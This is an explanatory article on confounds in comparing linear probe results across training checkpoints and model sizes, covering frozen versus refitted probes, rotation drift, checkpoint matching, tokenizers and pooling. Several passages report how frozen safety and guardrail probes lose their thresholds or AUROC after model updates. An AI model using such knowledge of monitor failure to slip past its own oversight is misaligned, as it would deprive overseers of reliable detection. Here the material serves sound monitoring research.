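# Comparing probe results across training checkpoints and model sizes: confounds and controls

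## What is compared when probes are run across checkpoints and model sizes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to find out whether they carry information about some property of the input. Activations are the numbers the network computes from an input using its weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. In most current work, the network is a language model, which predicts the next piece of a text, and the property is something like whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a request is harmful. If a probe can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones using only the activations, the activations must contain information about grammaticality in a form that a simple classifier can use.

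Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted such probes to image classifiers and suggested thinking of them as thermometers at many points in a network. The analogy works well for one network at one moment. It is less reliable for comparing a network with a larger one, or with itself later in training, because each probe is trained on the activations of the network it measures.

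### Fitting and scoring a linear probe

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of similar layers. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result back to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the token's starting vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. Most probes take it as input. The number of coordinates in the vector is the hidden width, written *d*.

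Suppose the property has two values, grammatical and ungrammatical. A researcher picks a layer and a token position, runs each labeled sentence through the model and stores the vector *h* found there. The probe multiplies each coordinate of *h* by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and squashes the total into a probability:

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)).

Logistic regression fits the probe by choosing the *d* weights in *w* and the constant *b* so that the correct labels get high probability, usually with an added penalty on large weights. Alain and Bengio point out that this fitting problem is convex, so the optimizer cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. The language model's weights stay frozen during fitting. The researcher then scores the probe on held-out sentences, because a probe with many weights can do well on its training examples by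 memorizing them.

A mass-mean probe is computed without optimization. Its direction is the average activation of grammatical sentences minus that of ungrammatical ones. The probe subtracts the overall mean from a sentence's activation and classifies the sentence as grammatical if the result has a positive dot product with this direction. This probe also has *d* weights.

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of held-out sentences that the probe labels correctly. Many papers report AUROC instead, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect probe).

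The residual stream has no privileged set of axes. Elhage and colleagues explain that rotating it, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Coordinate 17 therefore has no meaning of its own and need not correspond to coordinate 17 in another model. Models of different widths also have different numbers of coordinates, so researchers normally fit a new probe for each size.

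### The two comparisons

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved during training. Running the same probing procedure on a series of checkpoints shows how the probe results change over training. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, wrote prompts that paired six names with six tasks, added distracting text, and then asked for the task of one name. They used a probe to predict the correct task from the residual stream at the last token. Across the released checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B, a model with 1.4 billion weights, the probe's accuracy rose from 0.261 to 0.972, where chance is 0.167. They detected no clear rise for Pythia-410M.

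The other comparison is between finished models of different sizes. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, Li and Kim (2026) fitted mass-mean probes to 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion weights and tested them on 67 sets of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A probe succeeded on a set if it beat probes fitted to shuffled labels significantly and by at least five percentage points. The share of sets on which probes succeeded ranged from 13.4% for Pythia-14M to 94.0% for Qwen3-14B, and model size was the best predictor of this share. However, those two models come from different developers, so they differ in much more than size.

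For its main result, *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) compares models from one family, Qwen2.5. With a million labeled statements, half of them false, probe error (1 minus AUROC) fell from 0.18 on the smallest model (0.5 billion weights) to 0.056 on the largest (72 billion). Each doubling of model size cut the error by about 14%.

### Model suites

A model suite is a set of models of different sizes that one team trains with the same recipe on the same data. Probing studies that compare checkpoints or model sizes most often use Pythia, a suite from the research group EleutherAI. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (*Pythia*, 2023) trained eight sizes on the same English text in the same order and released 154 checkpoints of each: one at step 0, ten at the powers of two from step 1 to step 512, and one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. A step covers about 2.1 million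 tokens, so a full run covers about 300 billion. The table also includes OLMo 2, a newer family from the Allen Institute for AI (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, 2025).

| Model | Layers | Hidden width | Tokenizer | Public checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 6 | 512 | GPT-NeoX-20B | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 768 | same | 154 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 1,024 | same | 154 |
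| Pythia-1B | 16 | 2,048 | same | 154 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 2,048 | same | 154 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 | 2,560 | same | 154 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 4,096 | same | 154 |
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 5,120 | same | 154 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 32 | 4,096 | based on cl100k | thousands across the family |
| OLMo 2 13B | 40 | 5,120 | same as OLMo 2 7B | as above |
| OLMo 2 32B | 64 | 5,120 | same as OLMo 2 7B | as above |

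Width and depth do not always increase together across the Pythia models. Pythia-1B is twice as wide as Pythia-410M but has a third fewer layers. This helps a little in separating the effects of width and depth, because Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B differ in depth but not width, while Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-6.9B differ in width but not depth. Neither pair isolates one variable perfectly, since the learning rate also falls as the models grow, from 0.001 at 70M to 0.00012 at 12B.

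The released files also have defects. *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, an independent researcher's write-up, found that the main weight files in the standard release of Pythia-2.8B were identical at every training step. A probe curve over those files would be flat whatever the model had learned, so Ravulapalli and Chadha left that size out. EleutherAI has been repairing the files. The same write-up found that the 2.8B model in the suite's second version, which EleutherAI meant to train on de-duplicated text, was probably trained on the ordinary text instead. Pythia Paths, a set of notes on the released files, adds that the 6.9B and 12B models used a different random initialization scheme from the smaller ones. The Pythia models therefore share one training recipe only approximately, and anyone relying on that should check the particular files they use.

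OLMo 2 departs further from the ideal because its three finished models differ in the amount of training text (4.05, 5.6 and 6.6 trillion tokens) as well as in size. Each finished model is also an average of several late training runs, so it is not simply the last point in the sequence of checkpoints. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) provides more examples, with checkpoints from Pythia, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and the LLM360 project.

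### A running example

Suppose a researcher has 2,000 sentences, half grammatical and half not, in pairs such as "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump". The researcher fits a linear probe on 1,600 of them and tests it on the other 400, the split Li and Kim use when they fit and test on the same dataset. They do this for a small model with 6 layers and width 512 (the dimensions of Pythia-70M) and a large one with 36 layers and width 5,120 (those of Pythia-12B).

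Suppose the probe gets 70% of the test sentences right on the small model and 85% on the large one (invented figures). With 400 test sentences, the standard error of each score is about two percentage points, so chance in the choice of test sentences does not explain the 15-point gap. It is less obvious what the large model's higher score measures.

### What a probe score depends on

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, writes the score as a function of the probe, the model, the data that trained the model and the labeled data that trained the probe. For comparisons, it helps to split these further into the representation, the family of probe, the way the researcher fits it, the examples, and the layer and token the activations come from. The score depends jointly on all of these, and changing any one of them can change the score even when the model stays the same.

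The number of examples shows how large this effect can be. Wu and Wei describe the error with *D* labels as

error = floor + (0.5 − floor) × *D*₀/(*D*₀ + *D*),

where the floor is the error the probe would reach with unlimited labels, 0.5 is the error of guessing, and *D*₀ is the number of labels that covers half the distance between them. *D*₀ is about 8,200 for their smallest Qwen2.5 model and about 240 for the largest. At 1,600 labels, as in the running example, the formula gives errors of roughly 0.45 and 0.12, a gap of 0.33. With a million labels the measured gap was 0.12. The models are the same in both cases. A researcher with the smaller budget would report a difference almost three times as large.

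Probe results also depend on which layer is read. Li and Kim always read the last layer, and they acknowledge that the choice of layer can change accuracy substantially. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses whichever layer did best on a separate development set, and the middle layers generally did best. In Pythia-1.4B, Ravulapalli and Chadha found that the gap between the best layer and the last one widened steadily over training, to 0.317, so the shape of the curve across checkpoints depends on the layer.

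Hewitt and Liang (2019) compared two families of probe in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. A linear probe and a small neural network scored almost the same at identifying parts of speech (97.2% and 97.3%), but the neural network was far better at memorizing random labels.

Several of these things can change even when the code stays the same, because some of its instructions depend on the model. Reading the last layer means reading layer 6 in the small model of the running example and layer 36 in the large one. Fitting one weight per coordinate creates 512 weights in the small model and 5,120 in the large one, and the larger number exceeds the number of training sentences. The penalty on large weights keeps the same numerical setting, but its effect depends on how large the activations are. The table lists what varies in each kind of comparison.

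| | Checkpoints of one model | Sizes within Pythia | Pythia against OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden width | fixed | 512 to 5,120 | can match (4,096 at about 7B) |
| Number of layers | fixed | 6 to 36 | can match (32 at about 7B) |
| Tokenizer | fixed | fixed | differs |
| Normalization inside the layers | fixed | fixed | differs |
| Overall size of the activations | can change | can change | can change |
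| How evenly activations spread over directions | can change | can change | can change |
| Direction that separates the classes | can drift | no shared axes | no shared axes |
| Amount of training text | grows | same at the same step | differs |

Checkpoints of one model share the same width, depth and tokenizer, but the magnitude and spread of their activations can still differ because nothing in training holds them constant.

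### Two explanations of a rising curve

One explanation of a rising curve is that the property became easier to read, meaning that the two classes moved further apart along some direction relative to the scatter within each class. The other is that the activations became larger, wider or differently shaped, which affected how the probe was fitted. Papers often state the first explanation when their evidence fits either. Imprecise terms add to the confusion. Belinkov notes that this literature often uses terms such as quality, readability and usability without defining them precisely.

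Suppose we multiply every activation at some checkpoint by ten. Any direction that separated the classes before still separates them equally well, so the property is no easier to read. But a logistic probe with a penalty on squared weights can now make the same predictions with weights a tenth as large, at a hundredth of the penalty, so it will fit the training sentences more closely, and its test accuracy may go up or down. The accuracy of a mass-mean probe on centered activations would not change, because the scaling does not change the sign of any score. Two researchers using these two probes on the same checkpoints could report different trends, one rising and one flat, without either making a coding error.

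The two explanations can both be true. Training that pushes two classes apart also changes the shape of the activations, so some changes in shape are what the researcher hopes to detect. Neither explanation establishes that the model uses the property when it produces text, which Belinkov treats as a separate, causal question. To help distinguish the explanations, the researcher can equalize the number of coordinates available to the probe and the scale of the activations. In the running example, most of the fifteen-point gap should then remain if grammaticality is easier to read in the large model, and the gap should shrink if it came from width and scale.

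## Refitting or freezing the probe, and lining up checkpoints

A researcher following a property through training can either refit the probe, training a new one on each checkpoint's activations, or freeze it, training it at one checkpoint and applying it unchanged to the others. Refitting shows whether a linear classifier can read the property at each checkpoint, whatever direction it lies along. Freezing shows whether the direction and threshold found at one checkpoint also work for the others.

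A frozen probe and a refitted one can give very different results. Suppose the researcher in the running example fits a grammaticality probe on the small model at step 20,000, where it scores 65%. At the final checkpoint, that frozen probe scores 52% and a refitted one scores 70% (these figures are invented). Grammaticality became easier for a probe to read, but its direction moved. If the researcher used only the frozen probe, they would report that the model had lost the information.

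A probe must be refitted for a model of a different width, and equal width does not help much if the models were trained separately. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared nine Pythia-70M models trained from different random starting weights and found that their residual streams differed by rotations indistinguishable from random ones. Comparisons across separately trained models therefore need refitted probes, while frozen probes are suited to comparing checkpoints of one model or models fine-tuned from it.

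### How a change of coordinates breaks a frozen probe

Suppose that between two checkpoints every activation *h* becomes

*h*′ = *a* *R* *h* + *t*,

where *R* is a rotation, *a* is a positive number and *t* is a fixed vector. The classes are exactly as separable as before. A refitted probe can use the weights *w*′ = *R* *w* / *a* and the constant *b*′ = *b* − *w*′ · *t*, which give every sentence the score it had at the earlier checkpoint. A frozen probe computes *a* (*w* · *R* *h*) + *w* · *t* + *b* instead, and each part of the change damages it differently.

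The shift *t* adds the same number, *w* · *t*, to every score. If grammatical sentences score around +1 and ungrammatical ones around −1, a shift that adds 3 makes the probe classify every sentence as grammatical, and accuracy drops to 50%. AUROC stays the same because the order of the sentences has not changed. Rescaling by *a* also preserves the order, but it moves scores relative to the constant *b*, so accuracy can fall unless *b* is zero. Rotation is more serious because the probe uses a different mixture of the original coordinates and can rank the sentences differently.

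| Change between checkpoints | Frozen probe: AUROC | Frozen probe: accuracy | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same shift for every activation | unchanged | can fall to chance | unchanged |
| Rescaling by a positive number | unchanged | can fall | unchanged, except through the penalty on weights |
| Rotation | can fall to chance or below | can fall | unchanged |
| Classes move closer together | falls | falls | falls |

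Real changes mix all of these, but the table helps with diagnosis. If a frozen probe loses accuracy but keeps its AUROC, the likely cause is a shift or a change of scale. If its AUROC falls while a refitted probe still performs well, the direction moved.

Frozen probes often keep their AUROC after a model update while their old thresholds stop working. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, froze probes for harmful requests, along with thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and tested them before and after 16 public model updates. In the worst case, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. No probe's AUROC moved by more than 0.0058 in their main comparisons. Judged by AUROC alone, these probes would have looked stable, while accuracy at the old threshold might have suggested that the model's representation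 had decayed.

### How far directions move

McCann also measured drift within one training run, at layer 3 of a Pythia-70M model between step 3,000 and step 143,000. The readout was a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. McCann scored it by explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for doing no better than always guessing the average activation. The autoencoder scored 0.907 on the checkpoint where McCann fitted it and −0.86 on the final one. After McCann fitted a rotation between the two sets of activations, it scored 0.73.

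These numbers come from autoencoders and can't be read as probe accuracies. An autoencoder has to reproduce the whole vector, so any shift or rescaling increases its error, while a probe reads only one direction. McCann's method for fitting rotations also centers both sets of activations, so some of the recovery may come from correcting a shift. The rotation was still large. Based on the distance McCann reports between it and no rotation, it turned a typical direction by about 44 degrees.

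Later in training the movement may be smaller. In a toy model that McCann trained on bracket sequences, an autoencoder carried from step 30,000 to step 58,000 still explained 90 to 95% of the variance without any rotation. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) trained probes at step 200,000 of OLMo 3 7B to predict whether the model would solve a given problem, then applied them to later checkpoints. A small transformer that takes the model's hidden states as input had an AUROC of 0.76 at step 200,000 and 0.75 at the last checkpoint. A probe made of small adjustments to the model's own weights fell from 0.67 to 0.57. Neither probe is linear, so the stable result does not show that any single direction stayed fixed. Step 200,000 is about a seventh of the way through the main stage of that run, whereas McCann started from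 the first 2% of Pythia's. None of these studies carried the same kind of linear probe forward from both an early and a late checkpoint, so they cannot establish when directions settle.

Liu and colleagues present their results as a grid, with rows for the checkpoint used to fit the probe and columns for the checkpoint used to test it. This is a good format to copy. The diagonal contains the refitted scores, and each row shows how fast a probe goes out of date.

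### The cosine argument

We can estimate how much class separation a probe loses after a given rotation. Suppose the two classes are round Gaussian clouds of equal spread, and the probe's direction makes an angle θ with the line joining their centers. Projecting onto the probe's direction multiplies the distance between the centers by cos θ but leaves the spread unchanged, because a round cloud is equally wide in every direction. The class separation *d*′, which is the distance between the class means in units of the spread, is therefore also multiplied by cos θ. At 30 degrees, the probe keeps 87% of it.

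Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested the estimate on probes that separate safe from unsafe prompts. Tsatsos took probes from four base models and applied them unchanged to versions that DeepSeek had distilled by fine-tuning on a stronger model's written reasoning. The direction between the class averages had turned by 30.5 to 35.1 degrees, so by the estimate a probe should keep 82 to 86% of the separation. The probes kept 88 to 98% of what a probe fitted on the distilled model could get.

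The excess is only suggestive. Tsatsos calls it exploratory, and the confidence interval excludes the prediction in only one of the four families. For instruction-tuned versions of the same base models, the probes exceeded the cosine prediction in two families and fell short of it in the other two. The estimate is also likely to be off because real activation clouds are not round and a logistic probe does not point along the line between the class averages, so the angle Tsatsos measured is not exactly the one that matters for the probe.

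AUROC hides much of this loss. If the best probe on a model reaches 0.93 and a rotated one keeps 87% of the separation, the rotated probe still reaches about 0.90. Tsatsos found that the AUROC of transferred probes changed by between −0.011 and +0.010 from the base models to the distilled models. But the distilled models were also slightly easier to read, and refitted probes beat the transferred ones by 0.006 to 0.033. Comparing a frozen probe with its own earlier score mixes the two effects, and a flat curve can mean that the property became easier to read about as fast as the probe's direction became outdated. It is better to compare the frozen probe with one refitted on the same checkpoint.

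Some researchers skip the transfer test and compare the weights of refitted probes by their cosine, which tends to exaggerate drift. In Tsatsos's data, the class-average directions of the base and distilled models had cosines of 0.82 to 0.86, but the probes' weights had cosines of only 0.67 to 0.77. Two probes fitted on different halves of the data from one checkpoint would not agree perfectly either, so their cosine is the ceiling for judging the cosine between checkpoints.

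### Realigning a frozen probe

If the activations have only changed coordinates, a researcher can estimate the change and undo it by running the same texts through both checkpoints, without labels. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested this mainly on small transformers of width 256 trained on templated stories. Probe performance fell to nearly chance after 1,500 more training steps in all three runs, and was at chance in all six transfers between runs. An affine map (a linear map plus a shift), fitted on about 7,000 pairs of activations, restored the probes in all nine cases. In the three cases where Dingeto compared types of map, rotation alone recovered about half of the loss, and most of the rest required stretching or shearing along 16 to 64 directions.

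Only three of the nine cases compare checkpoints of one run, so the headline figure is mostly about separately trained models. The result is also weaker evidence of preserved geometry than it might seem. Fitting a least-squares map from new activations to old ones and then applying the old probe gives the same answer as training a new linear probe to predict the old probe's scores. Affine realignment is therefore a form of refitting, and its success shows that the old probe's information is still linearly readable. A rotation preserves all distances and angles, so if a rotation alone restores a probe's performance, that is much stronger evidence that the geometry is unchanged.

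On larger models, Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, froze four kinds of safety probe on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B and then updated the models in twelve ways. Fine-tuning cut AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43 to 54% of cases, depending on the method, while storing the weights at lower precision did so in about 2%. The share of damaged cases ranged from 8% for probes of whether the model should refuse to 57% for probes that detect personal information. In a sample of 42 cases, refitting recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. In a separate test, realignment without labels repaired all 111 damaged cases. Duan counted a case as repaired if it regained half of the loss or got back above 0.70. That standard is lenient, but the worst-hit probes recovered almost completely.

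Shire and Kim add a caution about reporting accuracy. In their tests, realignment preserved AUROC, but with the more flexible of their two maps, the share of harmless prompts flagged at the old threshold was always well off target.

Refitting also reveals a genuine loss of information. Dingeto trained Pythia-160M with an added objective that kept certain words readable from its activations, then removed the objective and continued training. The AUROC of probes refitted at each snapshot fell from 0.98 to 0.83 within 250 steps and 0.79 within 2,000, close to the 0.77 of a model that never had the objective. No realignment could have recovered that information for a linear probe. A decline in a model's own answers does not prove such a loss. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions on judging whether a person or an AI wrote a German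 text. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but post-training made the models' own answers worse at separating them, by an average of 0.34 in *d*′.

### Steps, tokens or validation loss

The horizontal axis also has to be chosen. Within Pythia, training steps are convenient because the model sizes share a batch size and learning-rate schedule shape (*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, 2024) as well as a data order. At step 50,000, the small and large models have therefore been trained on the same text and are at the same stage of the schedule.

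Step numbers aren't reliably comparable across model suites. Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, used about 131,000 tokens per step, a sixteenth of Pythia's 2.1 million. The OLMo run sampled in *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) covers four trillion tokens in 1,907,359 steps, the same number of tokens per step as Pythia. But at step 143,000, Pythia has finished training and the OLMo model is 7.5% of the way through its main stage. OLMo 3 restarts its step count at each of three stages, as the checkpoint list in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) shows, so "step 1,000" can refer to any of three checkpoints. Cumulative tokens are a safer axis for comparing checkpoints, although the same number of tokens can represent different amounts of text under different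 tokenizers.

Matching checkpoints by tokens seen gives the models the same amount of training text, but a larger model usually learns more from it. By the end of training it predicts text better, and its higher probe score may only reflect that. To control for this, one can match checkpoints on validation loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token of held-out text. Petty and colleagues did this to study depth. They trained models with equal numbers of weights but different numbers of layers, and for each deeper model they picked the intermediate checkpoint whose loss equaled the shallowest model's final loss. They then fine-tuned the matched checkpoints on tasks that combine familiar words and structures in new ways. The deeper models still generalized better, so their advantage was not only a by-product of better language modeling. Petty and colleagues did not use probes,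 but the same procedure works for probe comparisons.

| Matched on | What it equalizes | What still differs |
|---|---|---|
| Step, within Pythia | text read, number of updates, stage of the schedule | loss |
| Tokens, across suites | approximate amount of text | loss, content of the text, stage of the schedule |
| Validation loss | average quality of prediction | text read, stage of the schedule |
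| End of training | both models are finished | loss and, across suites, amount of text |

None of these matches changes hidden width, so the problems with a wider probe all remain. Recognizing grammatical sentences presumably helps a model predict text, so part of any gain in grammaticality shows up as lower loss, and matching on loss removes that part along with the difference in general ability. A gap between sizes that remains after matching is good evidence that size matters beyond general ability, but a gap that disappears is harder to interpret.

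Matching checkpoints by loss also works less well when the model sizes are far apart. Petty and colleagues compared models with the same number of weights. In the running example, the large model would pass the small model's final loss early in its run, when it had read much less text and its activations might still be changing quickly. It helps to plot the probe score against both tokens and loss, because a conclusion that holds on only one of these axes applies only to models matched on that measure.

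### Checkpoint spacing and distinct files

Pythia's public checkpoints are sparse early in training and dense late, relative to each doubling of the step count. Steps 1 to 512 span nine doublings and have ten checkpoints, while the last doubling, from step 72,000 to 143,000, has 72. A linear axis squeezes the early checkpoints together at the left edge, and an average or trend computed over all 154 checkpoints mostly describes late training. Neighboring late checkpoints are nearly the same model, so they do not count as independent observations. Using checkpoints spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic axis avoids most of these problems.

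Published checkpoint selections often mix logarithmic and even spacing. *Who Put the I in AI?* uses 34 checkpoints of Pythia-410M, spaced logarithmically up to step 1,000 and evenly afterwards. The 27 Pythia checkpoints in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* include steps 3,000 and 13,000 with nothing in between, a more than fourfold increase in training. If a property became readable in that gap, the curve would jump whether the change was sudden or gradual. Probing a few extra checkpoints around any apparent jump takes little compute.

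Before any of this, the researcher should confirm that the checkpoint files differ. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) computes a hash (a short fingerprint of a file's contents) for every checkpoint's weights and stops if two steps in one run share a hash. This caught the duplicate Pythia-2.8B files mentioned earlier, which would have passed checks of file size and loading. A checkpoint may also hold copies of its weights in several formats, not all of them correct, so the hash has to cover the copy that the software loads. *Reader--Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (2026) looks for the formats in a fixed order and checks every file that it reads. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) flags a checkpoint defect in another model size, Pythia-1B.

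Checkpoint files with distinct hashes can still be labeled with the wrong step. Computing the validation loss at every checkpoint helps catch this, because a file from the wrong step will usually have a loss that stands out from its neighbors. The researcher also needs these losses to match models on them.

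## Tokenizers, pooling and the position that is read

A transformer builds one residual-stream vector per token, so its tokenizer determines how many vectors a sentence gets and which text each one represents. If one tokenizer has a token for "likes" and another splits the word into "like" and "s", then in "These dogs likes to jump" the first model has one vector for the verb and the second has two, which moves every later word one position along. A probe on the fourth token therefore reads "to" in the first model and "s" in the second.

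Tokenization rules also differ between model families. According to *TokDrift* (2025), many tokenizers group digits in runs of up to three, while Qwen's gives each digit its own token. A year such as 2024 therefore takes two tokens under the first rule and four under Qwen's.

The models and checkpoints in one suite share a tokenizer, so differences in how text is split into tokens cannot explain the 15-point gap in the running example. They could if the researcher replaced the large model with OLMo 2 13B, which has the same width but a different tokenizer.

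The risk of a tokenizer confound depends on which models are compared. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models and found that the share of English words split by the tokenizer was 39.1% for Pythia-6.9B, 35.9% for OLMo 2 7B, 16.6% for Gemma 2 2B and 2.2% for DeBERTa-v3-large. Tokenizers also cluster by vocabulary. Of the ten in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), those of OLMo 2 and Llama 3 fell into one cluster, and those of GPT-2 and Mistral into another.

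Li and Subramani's results at the embedding layer show the tokenizer's effect almost in isolation. Before the first transformer layer runs, a token's vector depends only on which token it is. They trained a probe on these vectors to predict a word's dictionary form from its last piece. In French it scored 0.541 on both Qwen2.5 1.5B and Qwen2.5 7B, although the second model is more than twice as wide. In Russian it scored 0.315 on both. Small Goldfish models, each trained on a single language, scored 0.888 in French and 0.896 in Russian. The Qwen models share a tokenizer, so the last piece carries the same information about the word in both, and most of the gap to Goldfish probably reflects how often that piece identifies the word. A quarter of the way up the network the gap had reversed, with the Qwen models scoring 0.896 and 0.960 in Russian and Goldfish 0.854. The pattern is less clear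 in English, where the two Qwen models already differed at the embedding layer (0.845 and 0.916).

### Tying labels to characters

Some labels, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, belong to a word. The researcher should store these with the positions of the word's first and last characters, because a token index means something different under each tokenizer. Most tokenizer software reports which characters each token covers, so a short script can find the tokens that overlap a word. Many tokenizers attach the preceding space to a word, which makes "dogs" at the start of a text a different token from "dogs" in the middle.

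Different tokenizers often split the same word differently. *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference* (Ács, Kádár and Kornai, 2021) compared two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa. Their tokenizers segmented only 58 of 2,800 test words identically, and both left 51 of those whole.

### Pooling over word pieces

When a tokenizer splits a word into several pieces, the researcher needs a pooling rule that turns their vectors into one. Ács and colleagues tested nine such rules in nine languages, using small neural-network probes on the sixth of each model's twelve layers. For gender, case and verb form, a small attention network that learned how much weight to give each piece did best, and taking the first piece did worst. The attention network put the most weight on the last piece for more than 80% of words. For parts of speech, a small recurrent network did best, and attention did almost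 as badly as taking the first piece. The choice mattered little for named entities. Ács and colleagues recommend trying at least three rules.

This older evidence comes from models in which every token draws on the whole sentence. In a decoder-only model such as Pythia, a token cannot draw on later tokens, so the first piece of a split word is computed without the rest of the word, and the whole word is available only from the last piece onward. Li and Subramani read the last piece for this kind of model, but note that it may not be the best choice for every architecture.

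The choice can matter far more than the difference between the models. Dang, Raviv and Galke (2024), in *Tokenization and Morphology in Multilingual Language Models*, compared mT5, which uses word pieces, with ByT5, which reads text byte by byte. Both have an encoder and a decoder, and they share training data and objective. The probes covered 43 grammatical tasks in 17 languages, with these average accuracies:

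| | Last piece | Average of pieces | Effect of pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| mT5 | 82.57 | 75.28 | 7.29 |
| ByT5 | 82.86 | 76.40 | 6.46 |
| ByT5 minus mT5 | 0.29 | 1.12 | |

Changing the pooling rule moves accuracy by 6 to 7 points, while the models differ by about 1 point at most under the same rule. Comparing mT5's last-piece score from one study with ByT5's average-pooling score from another would put mT5 ahead by 6.2 points. Comparing mT5's average-pooling score with ByT5's last-piece score would put ByT5 ahead by 7.6.

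Even the small gap between the models is doubtful. Each task had 200 test examples, which gives each average a standard error of about 0.4 points, and Dang and colleagues ran each experiment only once. With last-piece pooling, mT5 scored 13.00% on Hindi case, while ByT5 scored 81.58%. The task has two classes, so guessing would give about 50% on balanced data, and mT5's score looks more like a failed fit than a missing representation. If mT5 had matched ByT5 on this task, its average would have risen by 1.6 points, more than either gap in the table.

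Learned pooling adds weights to the probe. In the experiments by Ács and colleagues, the probe grew from about 40,000 weights to 77,000 with attention pooling and 330,000 when pooling with a recurrent network, so part of any gain may come from the larger probe.

### Where to read a whole sentence

A grammaticality label applies to the whole sentence, so a probe usually reads either the last token or an average over all tokens. In a decoder-only model, the vectors at "These" and "dogs" are identical for both sentences in the running example's pair, because the model has not yet reached the verb. An average over five tokens therefore includes two that carry no information about the label. Reading only the last token avoids this, but all the information the probe needs must then be present at that position. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) calls this an information bottleneck and favors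 averaging for text embeddings.

In recent tests on decoder-only models, the best reading rule depended on the task. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared reading rules on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. When the task was to detect whether an answer was true, reading the last token gave AUROCs of 0.957 to 0.969, and averaging over tokens lowered them by 0.007 to 0.016. For the sentiment of reviews, averaging did better by 0.006 to 0.015, though none of these gains was significant after correction for multiple tests. They suggest that sentiment is spread over a whole review, which would explain why averaging doesn't hurt on that task. Taking the highest score of any token was worse for all six combinations of model and task, but they had fitted the probe's direction on last tokens only, which puts that rule at a disadvantage.

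*PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) tested 19 pooling rules on 17 properties of longer passages. Averaging over tokens reached a mean AUROC of 0.770, the last token 0.764, and the best rule, a hierarchical one, 0.780. These means understate how much the choice of rule matters for some properties, because five of the 17 scored near or below chance under every rule. On properties of middling difficulty, the hierarchical rule beat the last token by 0.042 to 0.113. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026), which used Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, averaging the last few tokens was competitive with the last token on one dataset and often worse on the other.

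Averaging can also mean either scoring the average vector or scoring every token and then averaging the scores. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does the second. Both give the same result for a linear probe with fixed weights. The results differ if one probe is trained on single tokens and the other on averages, so a report should state what the probe was trained on.

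Reading the last token also requires that the text end in the same place for every model. A limit of 128 tokens does not ensure this, because token counts for the same text vary considerably between tokenizers, as *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) found across ten of them. Sadeghi and Becker cut sentences at word boundaries when fitting maps between models, so that the last token fell on the same word in each model. Some tokenizers also merge a final period with the line break after it. The simplest remedy is to end every sentence with the same mark and add nothing after it.

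### Beginning-of-text tokens

Some tokenizers put a special token at the start of every text. The Llama and Gemma tokenizers do this by default, but Pythia's does not. Code that drops the first position would remove the special token in Llama and the text's own first token, such as "These", in Pythia.

In a decoder-only model nothing precedes the beginning-of-sequence token, so its vector is the same for every text. Agarwal found that probes reading this position scored between 0.498 and 0.507 on the three models, which is about chance. Including the token in an average does more damage. If *v* is its vector and the text has *n* other tokens, the average contains the term *v*/(*n* + 1), which shrinks as the text gets longer, so a probe can recover the number of tokens from the average. If ungrammatical verb forms split into more pieces than grammatical ones, the number of tokens predicts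 the label, to a different degree under each tokenizer. The effect can be strong because first tokens often have very large activations.

Sadeghi and Becker excluded special tokens from pooling. A sensible policy is to start each text the way the model's training texts started and exclude the special token by its identity instead of its position.

### Choosing eligible items

Testing only single-token words removes the need for pooling, but researchers need to check that each word is a single token in every model. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) encoded each candidate word with a space before it and kept those that formed one token in each of three tokenizers. After this and earlier filters, such as keeping only one-syllable words, 2,220 of 123,455 dictionary entries remained.

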